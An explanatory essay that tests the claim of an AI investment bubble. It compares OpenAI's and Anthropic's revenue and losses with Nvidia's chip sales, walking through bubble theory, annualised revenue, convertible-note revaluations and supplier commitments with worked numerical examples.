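# Is AI investment a speculative bubble? Judging it by the sales of model makers and chip suppliers, and by past bubbles

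## What a bubble is, and how money moves through the AI industry

An asset is in a bubble when its price exceeds what its expected future income can justify, because buyers count on reselling at a higher price or overestimate that income. Since 2025 investors, economists and central banks have argued about whether AI is in one. Much of the argument is about a gap in sales. OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known model makers (companies that develop AI models and sell access to them), sell far less than Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips the models run on. Some observers take the gap as a sign that spending on AI has outpaced demand. Others think it is normal early in a large investment, when the equipment has to be in place before anyone can pay to use it. Both views depend on how money moves between these companies and on what people mean by "bubble".

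### The path of one dollar

Suppose a software company spends a dollar on Anthropic's model, Claude. It can pay Anthropic directly or buy through a cloud company, which buys chips, runs data centres and rents out computing. The largest cloud companies are Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which owns Google. If the software company buys through a cloud company, the cloud company keeps part of the dollar. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic still books the whole dollar as revenue and records the cloud company's part as a sales and marketing cost.

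Most of the dollar then goes on computing. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, so that spending took about 58 cents of each dollar, up from about 48 cents a quarter earlier. Anthropic attributed the increase to $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices. Some of this computing was used for things other than answering customers' requests, so the 58 cents are not the cost of serving a customer.

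Most of the payees are cloud companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, ranks the deals with Google and Amazon as the two largest. SpaceX, which also rents out data-centre capacity, charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month. A cloud company uses this income to pay for electricity, buildings and staff, and tries to recover what it spent on chips. If the chips came from Nvidia, the money spent on them has already gone to Nvidia, which designs its chips and pays other companies to make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. Nvidia also buys memory from firms such as SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC buys its most advanced machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

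Some AI spending doesn't go to Nvidia. Amazon designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, and Google develops its own, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. In April 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud, for capacity built on Trainium chips. In the same month, it agreed to take about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity. Anthropic's sales can therefore grow substantially without an equal rise in Nvidia's.

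Cloud companies buy chips before customers' money arrives, sometimes years before, and they want a promise that it will come. Model makers give that promise through compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease computing in future years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's customers have made no such promise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave at any time, while Anthropic would still have to pay the cloud companies.

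Commentators often describe Nvidia as a seller of "picks and shovels", comparing it to merchants who could grow rich selling tools in a gold rush while many of the diggers found nothing. By one account, Samuel Brannan, a Californian storekeeper, bought pans for 20 cents each in 1848 and sold them for $15. The phrase is much younger than the gold rushes. O'Toole (2021), in *When everybody is digging for gold*, found an 1876 story about a Melbourne shopkeeper who did well selling shovels, but no catchphrase before 1977, when a man in Florida applied it to do-it-yourself divorce kits. An investment manager used it as advice in 1981. The common attribution to Mark Twain seems to be false.

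Nvidia is like a merchant selling shovels to diggers in that it gets paid for its chips whether or not the buyer ever makes a profit. The comparison fits less well over several years. Once every digger has a shovel, the merchant needs new diggers, or old ones with money left, so Nvidia's future sales depend on how well its customers do.

### Revenue, profit, free cash flow and market value

Arguments about AI companies often use the word "money" for four different sums. An invented example shows how they differ. A small cloud company spends $100 million on chips that last five years, rents them out for $60 million a year, and pays $25 million a year for electricity and staff. The figures below are in millions of dollars and exclude tax.

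| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 60 | 60 |
| Running costs | 25 | 25 |
| Depreciation | 20 | 20 |
| **Profit** | **15** | **15** |
| Capital spending | 100 | 0 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−65** | **35** |

Revenue is what the company sold. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, here the chips. Accountants spread this cost over the chips' useful life, and the yearly share is depreciation. Profit is revenue minus running costs and depreciation. Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after capital spending. In the first year it is deeply negative, although the company reports a profit. Over five years, profit and free cash flow each total $75 million. But yearly profit depends on a guess about how long the chips will last. If they last three years, depreciation rises to $33 million a year and yearly profit drops below $2 million.

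Market value is a different kind of figure, calculated by multiplying the number of shares by the latest price paid for one. If the company has 10 million shares and the latest buyer paid $30 for one, its market value is $300 million, though nobody has paid that sum. If the next buyer pays $20, the market value falls by a third, even if the company's revenue hasn't changed.

The example also helps explain the gap between Nvidia's sales and those of the model makers. The chip supplier books its $100 million in year 1, when the cloud company takes in only $60 million. This investment pays for itself, even though a supplier outselling its customer by two thirds looks alarming. In years 2 to 5 the supplier sells nothing unless somebody orders more chips. The gap therefore reflects the chip buyers' forecast of their future revenue, which can be good or bad.

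Anthropic's accounts show how much the four sums can differ. For one half-year, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz notes that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same period. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed the noteholders, and accounting rules made it record the increase as a loss. By Sacra's figures, such revaluations made up $94.3 billion of a $104.0 billion net loss over the first nine months of 2026, while the operating loss was $1.3 billion. The net loss arose mostly because investors valued the company more highly, so it is poor evidence on whether the higher valuation was justified.

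### Price and fundamental value

In everyday speech a bubble is a price that shoots up and then collapses. Some economists use the word that way too, but Baumann and Janischewski (2025), in *What are Asset Price Bubbles?*, a survey of 122 papers, found another definition to be the most common. It compares an asset's price with its fundamental value, which is what the asset's expected future cash payments are worth today, after discounting for time and risk. Whatever is left over is the bubble component:

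price = fundamental value + bubble component

Discounting means marking down money that arrives later. To an investor who asks for a return of 10% a year, $110 a year from now is worth $100 today. When payments grow at a steady rate for ever, the sum of all the discounted payments shrinks to a short formula, the Gordon growth model:

fundamental value = next year's payment ÷ (required return − growth rate)

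Suppose a share trades at $150 and will pay $5 next year, with payments growing by 5% a year after that. To an investor who requires a 10% annual return, the share is worth $5 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $100.

| Expected growth | Fundamental value | Bubble component at a price of $150 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | $50 |
| 6% | $125 | $25 |
| 7% | $167 | −$17 |
| 8% | $250 | −$100 |

One percentage point of growth adds a quarter to the value, and two points turn an overpriced share into a cheap one. No company grows steadily forever, but the value is still sensitive to the growth rate when fast growth is temporary. If payments grow by 20% a year for ten years and by 4% after that, raising the 20% to 25% increases fundamental value by nearly 40%. In either case, more than two thirds of the value comes from payments over ten years away, for which nobody has any data.

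In a bubble, an asset's price is high today because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow, not because the fundamentals justify it. An investor might pay $150 for a share worth $100, for example, expecting to resell it for more than $150. The economist Joseph Stiglitz gave this explanation in 1990, and *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) treats it as the core of the idea. *Bubbles* (Brunnermeier, 2008) likewise describes owners who believe they can resell at a still higher price.

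This kind of bubble has to keep growing. At a price of $150 and a required return of 10%, the owner needs $15 in the first year. The share pays $5, so its price must rise by $10, to $160. Fundamental value, growing at 5%, will then be $105, so the bubble component will have grown from $50 to $55. It must grow at the full required return of 10% a year because it pays its owner nothing. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, derives this result and shows that the bubble could not exist if everyone agreed on the share's value and knew the last day it could trade. Nobody would overpay on that day, so nobody would the day before, and so on back to the present. This reasoning can fail when buyers disagree, because each may hope, without being irrational, to sell to someone more optimistic.

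A buyer can also overpay by expecting too much growth. Someone who expects 7% growth will pay $167 for the share, even if they intend to keep it for life. If growth turns out to be 5%, they have paid two thirds too much. Stiglitz's definition leaves this case out, but any judgement of AI investment should include it, because honest mistakes about growth are at least as easy to imagine as cynical bets on reselling at a higher price.

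### Fama's objection

Eugene Fama, the Chicago economist known for the theory that market prices reflect available information, doubts that anyone can identify bubbles. In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), he took the word to mean an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and he has long asked for evidence that such declines are predictable.

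His deeper objection, which he explained on The Joe Walker Podcast's *For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, is that nobody can check whether prices reflect all information without first taking a view on what the price should be. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, trace the point to a 1970 article by Fama. In the table above, an analyst who assumes 5% growth finds a $50 bubble in the share, but that assumption may be wrong. The required return is open to the same doubt, because an investor content with 9% would value the share at $125 even with growth at 5%. Every test for a bubble therefore also tests the analyst's model, and a failed test does not show whether the market or the model is wrong.

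The objection is strong, but it does not make all evidence useless. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) examines the 40 cases since 1928 in which a US industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. On average, these industries did about as well as the market over the next two years, as Fama would expect. But 21 of the 40 crashed, losing 40% or more within two years, and the risk of a crash rose with the size of the run-up. A steep rise therefore helps predict a crash, even though it does not predict low average returns. Growth is uncertain, but an analyst can work out how much of it a given price requires and then judge whether that much is plausible.

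### Three claims in one word

People who call AI a bubble may mean that AI companies' shares are overpriced, that companies are building too many data centres, or that buyers care only about resale. Any one of these claims can be true without the others.

Shares are overpriced when their price exceeds their fundamental value, so that whoever buys now will probably earn too little. Overbuilding means spending more on data centres than they will ever earn. The two often go together. *Why Bubbles Occur* notes that a price above fundamental value encourages people to create assets that cost more than they are worth. But companies can also overbuild when their shares are cheap. Wang and Chen describe part of the cloud companies' spending as defensive, meant to keep customers from going elsewhere, and such spending can waste money whatever the share price. Shares can also be overpriced without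 overbuilding. During a chip shortage, the seller earns exceptional profits, and investors may overpay for its shares because they assume that the shortage will last.

The claim about resale is the most sweeping. It says that only the prospect of selling to the next buyer supports the price, which is what people usually mean when they mention tulips. Real sales refute it. A company that pays for Claude every month is buying something to use, not to resell, and shareholders can hope for income from those sales. Many people may still buy AI shares to sell them next month, but resale isn't the only thing that could support the price.

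Sales alone are weak evidence against the other two claims. The share in the example does pay $5, but at $150 it may be a bargain or a mistake. The small cloud company would still have real customers if they paid $40 million a year instead of $60 million, but it would have only $15 million a year left after running costs. Over five years that comes to $75 million, which is less than the $100 million its chips cost.

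### Why the answer can differ from layer to layer

AI investors buy shares in chip companies, cloud companies, model makers and start-ups. Wang and Chen argue for judging each of these layers separately.

The chip companies have the best case on present evidence, with large sales, high margins and identifiable customers. But those customers are few and may be ordering more than they need while chips are scarce, in which case sales would drop once supply catches up. The cloud companies have other profitable businesses, so they could survive a poor return from renting out chips. Model makers are growing very fast, but they have heavy computing costs and compete with companies that give their models away. Anthropic has also promised to pay suppliers far more than its customers have promised to pay it. Start-ups vary the most. Some have become deeply integrated into their customers' businesses,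 while others offer little more than access to another company's model, which customers can quickly replace.

Trouble in one layer can also spread to the others. If customers stopped paying model makers, the cloud companies would be left with idle chips and contracts that might not be honored, and Nvidia would keep the money it had already received but lose its next orders. Nvidia's share price depends mostly on those orders. Its shares could be overpriced even though its sales are the most solid in the industry, and a loss-making model maker could be worth what investors pay for it.

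Most of the tests need the result of the one before, which sets their order. The first step is to count what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, which is complicated because companies report sales in different ways and over different periods. The next is to compare those sales with Nvidia's, then subtract the sales on both sides for which a supplier lent or gave its customer the money to buy. The remaining sales need to last, so the next questions are whether customers will keep paying and whether they will pay enough to cover the cost of the data centres. It makes sense to look at share prices, using valuation sums and statistical tests for bubbles, only after answering these questions. Tulips, NFTs, railways and telecoms come last, because a comparison with a past boom is worth little until it is clear which features of that boom AI shares.

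## Counting what OpenAI and Anthropic sell

By mid-November 2026, press reports gave at least four figures for Anthropic's sales, all of them correct: $17 billion, $33 billion, $68 billion and $81 billion. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the two larger figures. The $68 billion is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, and the $81 billion is what Anthropic would sell in a year at October's pace. OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its figures are fewer and less certain.

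To use any of these numbers, a reader has to know whether it is annualised or recognised revenue and which period it covers. Model makers also sell through cloud companies, which keep a share of the revenue, and only some figures include that share.

### Annualised and recognised revenue

Recognised revenue is what a company has earned in a past period under accounting rules. If a customer pays $12 million in January for a year of access, the company records $1 million of revenue each month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that many of Anthropic's customers pay by use, so the timing of its revenue depends on how much they use the models. Contracts for future service don't count as revenue until Anthropic delivers the service. Kahn puts the value of these contracts at about $10.8 billion in June 2026.

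Annualised revenue is a recent stretch of sales scaled up to a year. No accounting rule defines it. Most companies scale up recent revenue, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, but some scale up recent bookings, which are contracts that customers have signed. Anthropic uses revenue, and Ehsan gives its formula:

annualised revenue = 13 × usage fees for the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

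Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, so the formula works well when sales are steady. It is inaccurate when sales in the 28 days are unusual. Suppose a company normally earns $100 million in usage fees every 28 days and $20 million a month in subscriptions. In one 28-day period, a large customer pays $40 million to rewrite all its old software with the company's model, a job that will not recur. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

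| | Ordinary period | Period with the one-off job |
|---|---|---|
| Usage fees in 28 days | 100 | 140 |
| Monthly subscriptions | 20 | 20 |
| **Annualised revenue** | **1,540** | **2,060** |
| **Revenue the year actually brings** | **1,540** | **1,580** |

The job adds $40 million to the year's revenue and $520 million to the annualised figure. The press would report growth of 34% in a month, though the job raises the year's revenue by less than 3%.

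On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualised advertising revenue had climbed from $2 billion to $3 billion in under a month. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, the $3 billion came from scaling up a single day's revenue, on Cyber Monday, a major online shopping day in the United States. Annualised revenue of $2 billion is about $5.5 million a day, and $3 billion is about $8.2 million, so an extra $2.7 million on that one day would add $1 billion to the annualised figure.

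Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October. Usage brought in about 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year. If the whole October increase came from usage, it took only about $770 million of extra fees in 28 days. Ehsan lists the company's own cautions about annualised revenue: it is not a forecast, nobody outside the company has verified it, holidays can affect it, and it can include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules. The fourth-quarter accounts will show whether October was a fluke. If sales hold at their end-of-October pace, the quarter should bring in about $20 billion.

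Annualised figures should also be taken seriously, because when sales grow this fast, last year's accounts describe a much smaller company. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, a note from Sacra. That was nearly twice what the company had recognised in the whole year. In the next three months it recognised $4.7 billion, more than twice the quarterly revenue implied by the annualised figure, so even that figure was soon out of date.

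### How OpenAI arrives at $50 billion

OpenAI's method resembles Anthropic's. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), the company takes what it earns from active subscriptions over a period such as a month or a quarter and adds a projection of a year's usage from recent data. But OpenAI has not published a formula, and it declined to explain the calculation to Forlini for *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many days of usage it scales up, so $81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI may not measure quite the same thing.

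The $50 billion is OpenAI's figure for the end of November. Forlini takes it from a *Wall Street Journal* report, whose anonymous sources said it was about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what OpenAI had expected. The company must therefore have expected around $62 billion. According to Huxiu, the press had reported in October a forecast of $70 billion or more for the end of the year.

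Quarterly revenue can rise even when the annualised figure is flat. OpenAI recognised roughly $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter, but its sales grew during the quarter and ended it at a pace of $12.5 billion every three months. If that pace holds steady, fourth-quarter revenue will still be 25% higher than third-quarter revenue, and headlines in early 2027 could report healthy growth even though sales had been flat since September.

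Dates matter just as much when comparing the two companies. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $25 billion in February 2026, and Anthropic's was about $30 billion in March. Anthropic's had reached $47 billion by May, as Fortune (2026) reported, and comparing that figure with OpenAI's from February makes Anthropic look almost twice as large.

### Sales through a cloud company

Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, which keeps $25. The model maker spends $50 on computing. It can appear in the accounts in two ways:

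| | Booked in full | Booked after the partner's share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $75 |
| Partner's share, as a cost | $25 | none |
| Computing | $50 | $50 |
| **Operating profit** | **$25** | **$25** |

The profit is the same, but revenue is a third higher in the first column. Under accounting rules, the choice depends on who controls the service until the customer receives it. The model maker records the whole price as revenue if it has control, but only what the cloud company passes on if the cloud company does.

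When Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service, OpenAI books only its own share of the sales, whereas Anthropic books sales through cloud resellers in full. Asplund estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue in February 2026 was $25 billion by the company's own method, and would have been about $35 billion if it had counted the Azure sales in full. OpenAI's share of those sales made up an estimated 10% of the $25 billion, or $2.5 billion. Counting them in full adds about $10 billion, so Azure customers must have been paying about $12.5 billion a year, of which OpenAI booked a fifth.

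This affects how far ahead Anthropic is. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's. Raising OpenAI's revenue by 40%, as in February, brings it to about $14 billion and cuts the ratio to 1.2. The adjustment is rough because OpenAI has since gained the right to sell through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and its sales mix may have changed.

We can instead subtract the cloud companies' share from Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic does not appear to report this share separately, but it is part of the $3.17 billion it spent on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026 (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Even if the cloud companies had received all of that money, Anthropic's revenue for the half-year would fall only from $16.3 billion to $13.1 billion. Subtracting the same fraction from its third-quarter revenue leaves $13.7 billion, well above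 OpenAI's $10 billion. Anthropic was therefore ahead on either basis, but probably by less than the headlines suggested.

Revenue counted in full is better for judging what customers will pay for AI, while revenue after the partner's share is better for judging what the model maker has left to pay its own bills. Adding up the whole industry's sales can count the same money twice, since the $25 in the example can appear in both companies' revenue.

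### The figures since 2023

Anthropic's figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, and from two later amendments. The regulator does not vouch for a prospectus, as a notice on the cover states. But securities law makes a company liable for false statements in one, and outside auditors check the annual accounts. The 2026 accounts are a little less reliable because they are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

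The first version of Anthropic's prospectus gave results only through June. It described third-quarter revenue only as 86 times the revenue of the last quarter of 2024, which had been $197 million. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that this came to about $16.9 billion. A week later, Anthropic filed the exact figure, $16.956 billion.

In the table, amounts are in billions of dollars, and a dash marks a gap.

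| Period | Anthropic, recognised | Anthropic, annualised | OpenAI, recognised | OpenAI, annualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | — | — | about 1 (October) |
| 2024 | 0.39 | 0.8 (last quarter × 4) | — | — |
| 2025 | 4.6 | 9 (December) | about 13 | 20 (December) |
| First quarter 2026 | 4.7 | 30 (March) | 5.7 | 25 (February) |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.6 | 47 (May) | about 6.7 | — |
| Third quarter 2026 | 17.0 | 71 (September) | about 10 | about 50 (September) |
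| Since September 2026 | — | 81 (October) | — | about 50 (November) |

Anthropic's annual figures come from IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Anthropic's first-quarter revenue is the half-year total minus second-quarter revenue. OpenAI's figures need more caution. The $13 billion for 2025 is a press figure, though it is plausible for a company whose annualised revenue was $20 billion at the end of that year. According to Augment, the news site *The Information* reported the $5.7 billion for the first quarter. The $10 billion for the third quarter is calculated from Huxiu's statement that Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's. Landymore reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 50% from the second quarter to the third, which puts the second at about $6.7 billion.

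These figures come from different leaks, but they are consistent. The first three quarters add up to about $22.4 billion, and a fourth quarter at November's pace would bring the year to $35 billion. Huxiu reports that OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion for 2027, three times its 2026 figure, which would therefore also be $35 billion. The agreement doesn't prove any single number, but a large error in the third-quarter figure would make the two totals differ.

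OpenAI sold more than Anthropic until early 2026. By the second quarter Anthropic was far ahead, although part of its lead comes from booking partner sales in full. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that its revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Percentage growth normally falls as a company gets larger, but the dollar increase shrank too. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. This was the first time it had added less than in the previous quarter.

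The gap between the two kinds of revenue also suggests how fast sales grew within a quarter. In March, Anthropic's annualised revenue was nearly 60% above its first-quarter revenue multiplied by four, because sales were much higher at the end of the quarter than at the start. In September the gap was only 5%, so most of the third quarter's 47% growth had apparently happened by early in the quarter. Growth picked up in October, with a 14% rise, but a single month can't show whether faster growth has returned.

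OpenAI and Anthropic together recognised about $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. Their latest annualised figures add up to $131 billion. The $108 billion figure is fairer to compare with a supplier's quarterly accounts, because both count sales already made over three months. If October was a normal month, the $131 billion figure is closer to what the companies were selling at the end of the year.

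### What the losses measure

Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 was one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded, according to Nolan. OpenAI reportedly lost $13.5 billion in the third quarter. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Anthropic was in far worse shape.

Most of Anthropic's loss came from the rising value of its convertible notes. For example, suppose a company borrows $100 million through notes that holders can exchange for 10 million shares, each worth $10 at the time. A year later, investors value the company more highly and each share is worth $40, so the holders could exchange their notes for shares worth $400 million. If the company carries the notes in its accounts at current value, it must show a debt of $400 million and record the extra $300 million as a loss.

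No cash leaves the company. If the holders take the shares, the debt disappears and the company never repays even the original $100 million. The existing shareholders bear the cost. If they had 90 million shares, their ownership falls from 100% to 90% of the company, and they have given up a stake worth $400 million in exchange for $100 million. Their loss is real, but it doesn't show whether the company's products make money. Under the same rule, if the share price fell from $40 to $20, the company would record a gain of $200 million.

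Franzen gives the main parts of Anthropic's loss for the half-year, in billions of dollars:

| | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Operating expenses | −17.0 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.7** |
| Revaluation of convertible notes and similar instruments | −72.4 |
| Other non-cash charges on financial instruments | −8.7 |
| Everything else, on balance | +1.1 |
| **Net loss** | **−80.7** |

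The last item before the total is the total minus the other items. The "similar instruments" include agreements under which investors pay now and receive shares later. In the third quarter, revaluations accounted for another $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss. The same caution applies to Anthropic's 2025 net loss, which was $42 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion.

The operating loss is a better measure of the business, because it compares sales with the cost of computing, staff and marketing. Reports differ on how much of that cost is computing. Franzen and EconoTimes both give about $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Kahn gives $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for the computing and infrastructure used in research on future models, or $12.1 billion in all. The higher total can't be right, because adding the $3.15 billion for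 personnel and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships would bring it above the company's entire operating expenses. The $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay.

If the $2.4 billion figure is right, serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and the company had an operating loss mainly because it was paying to develop its next models. It could in principle report a profit by cutting that spending, but a model maker that stopped developing new models might not keep its customers for long. Cape Fear Advisors notes that models Anthropic had released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Spending on new models is therefore closer to a running cost than to an optional investment.

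Anthropic made an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a profit of $974 million in the second and a loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the third-quarter loss on expensive short-term computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches its employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted profit, $2.5 billion for the third quarter, which excludes the cost of donations and of the shares it gives to staff. Excluding the shares overstates profit, because staff would presumably want more cash without them, and issuing them reduces what the other owners hold.

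The $13.5 billion loss that Landymore reports for OpenAI is an operating loss, so it excludes the revaluation of notes. On revenue of about $10 billion, OpenAI had costs of roughly $2.35 for every dollar of sales, compared with $1.03 for Anthropic. The gap does not seem to be closing. According to Augment, OpenAI's operating loss in the first quarter was around 122% of revenue, or about $7 billion. By the third quarter the loss had almost doubled, while revenue had grown by about 75%. Booking partner sales in full would raise OpenAI's revenue and lower these percentages, but it would not change the loss in dollars.

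A company's operating loss can differ from the amount of cash it loses, because shares given to staff count as a cost without using cash, and because the company may collect from customers before it pays suppliers. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI burned $3.7 billion of cash, about half its operating loss. Anthropic attributed its positive operating cash flow in the first half partly to the timing of customer and supplier payments, an effect that can reverse in the next period. The two companies' figures aren't strictly comparable, because operating cash flow leaves out capital spending, which "cash burn" usually includes.

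OpenAI's use of cash rose sharply later in the year. Huxiu relays a forecast that the company will burn $45 billion in 2026, $20 billion more than it had expected. Its revenue forecast rose by only about $5 billion. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of it is cash, it would last nearly three years at the 2026 rate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion at the end of September, including an unused credit line, before it raised any money from the public.

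## Setting their sales beside Nvidia's

Nvidia sells more in a month than OpenAI and Anthropic together sell in a quarter. In the three months to October 25, 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, while the two model makers took in about $27 billion. Critics of AI spending often cite a ratio of this kind, but it is easy to misread, mainly because companies use chips for years after buying them.

### What Nvidia earns

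Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, and its profit rose slightly faster. The figures in the table are in billions of dollars. Most come from the results Nvidia published on November 17, and the free cash flow comes from Wraight (2026), *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*.

| | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
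| Revenue | 57.0 | 96.2 | 115.8 |
| Data-centre revenue | 51.2 | 89 | 107.6 |
| Gross margin | 73.4% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Operating income | 36.0 | 63.7 | 77.5 |
| Net income | 31.9 | 59.7 | 65.3 |
| Free cash flow | 22.1 | 21.3 | 43.8 |

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, was 74.8%, so it spent about 25 cents to make what it sold for a dollar. After research, staff and tax, it kept 56 cents of each dollar as net income. Few manufacturers earn close to that, and such profits depend on customers having no equally good alternative.

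For Nvidia, as for Anthropic, operating income is a safer measure of the core business than net income. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia's net income was $58.3 billion, more than its operating income of $53.5 billion, so something other than selling chips must have added to its profit.

Nvidia's free cash flow in the latest quarter was a third lower than its net income. Wraight reports that the money customers owed Nvidia rose from $38.5 billion in late January to $81.0 billion in late October, while inventory nearly doubled to $39.7 billion. The unpaid bills, which Nvidia has already recorded as revenue, equal about 64 days of sales, up from about 51 days in January. In August, Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that it had given certain customers with good credit ratings longer to pay for large orders.

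Part of the growth comes from selling more equipment for each data centre. Data centres are usually measured by the electricity they can draw, and Nvidia said on the August call that its possible revenue per gigawatt had risen from about $18 billion two chip generations ago to $40 billion with its newest system, Vera Rubin, which includes processors and networking equipment as well as AI chips. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports the system's sales in its first quarter on the market. So if Nvidia's revenue doubles, that doesn't mean twice as many data centres are being built.

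### Who buys the chips

The largest cloud companies and Meta, which Nvidia groups together as "hyperscalers", bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre equipment, and everyone else bought $47.5 billion. Tunguz (2026) points out in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that the big buyers are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's. So far they have kept buying from Nvidia too. Their purchases grew 71% in a year, and in August Amazon agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia chips by mid-2028.

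Purchases by customers outside the largest cloud companies nearly tripled over the same year. This group includes manufacturers, hospitals and banks, but much of its growth came from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that the group would make up roughly half of the company's data-centre business. Estrada (2026) called the results the toughest rebuttal yet to people who see a bubble.

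The rebuttal is weaker than it sounds. The group's share was 45% that quarter and fell to 44% the next. Kress said the largest cloud companies were also renting capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own, so some of the $47.5 billion depends on the same few customers as the $60.1 billion. The buyers most clearly independent of those cloud companies are companies that install the equipment on their own premises. Over the year to July, Nvidia sold $8 billion of this equipment to the car industry and $7 billion to finance, manufacturing and health care combined. Together, these sales averaged less than $4 billion a quarter, while the whole group bought $40 billion in the last quarter of that year.

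### What Nvidia has promised its own suppliers

Nvidia doesn't make its own chips, so it has to reserve parts and factory time long before it sells them. These purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing. Tunguz gives the same $390 billion figure. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that some supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

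Nvidia spent about $29 billion making the goods it sold last quarter. At that rate, the $390 billion in commitments would cover more than three years. But Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its next fiscal year, which ends in January 2028. At the gross margin it forecasts, its production costs would then be about $200 billion a year, and the commitments would cover a little under two years.

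This makes Nvidia more like a shovel merchant who has promised to buy two years' worth of shovels from the blacksmith, on the assumption that the number of diggers will keep growing quickly. If orders fell, Nvidia would lose sales and could also have to pay for parts it no longer needed. Its commitments are evidence that the company believes its own forecast, but they don't make the forecast more likely to be right.

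### Other suppliers, and how to avoid counting money twice

Nvidia's revenue was $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026, which ran from late January 2025 to late January 2026. Over nearly the same period Broadcom, which develops chips with Google and others, reported about $20 billion of AI revenue. AMD, Nvidia's closest direct competitor, reported $16.6 billion from data centres, including ordinary server processors as well as AI chips. TSMC, which manufactures chips for all three, had revenue of about $122 billion and attributed a high-teens percentage of it, or somewhat more than $20 billion, to AI chips. SK Hynix sold about $68 billion of memory for all purposes, and nearly half of that was operating profit.

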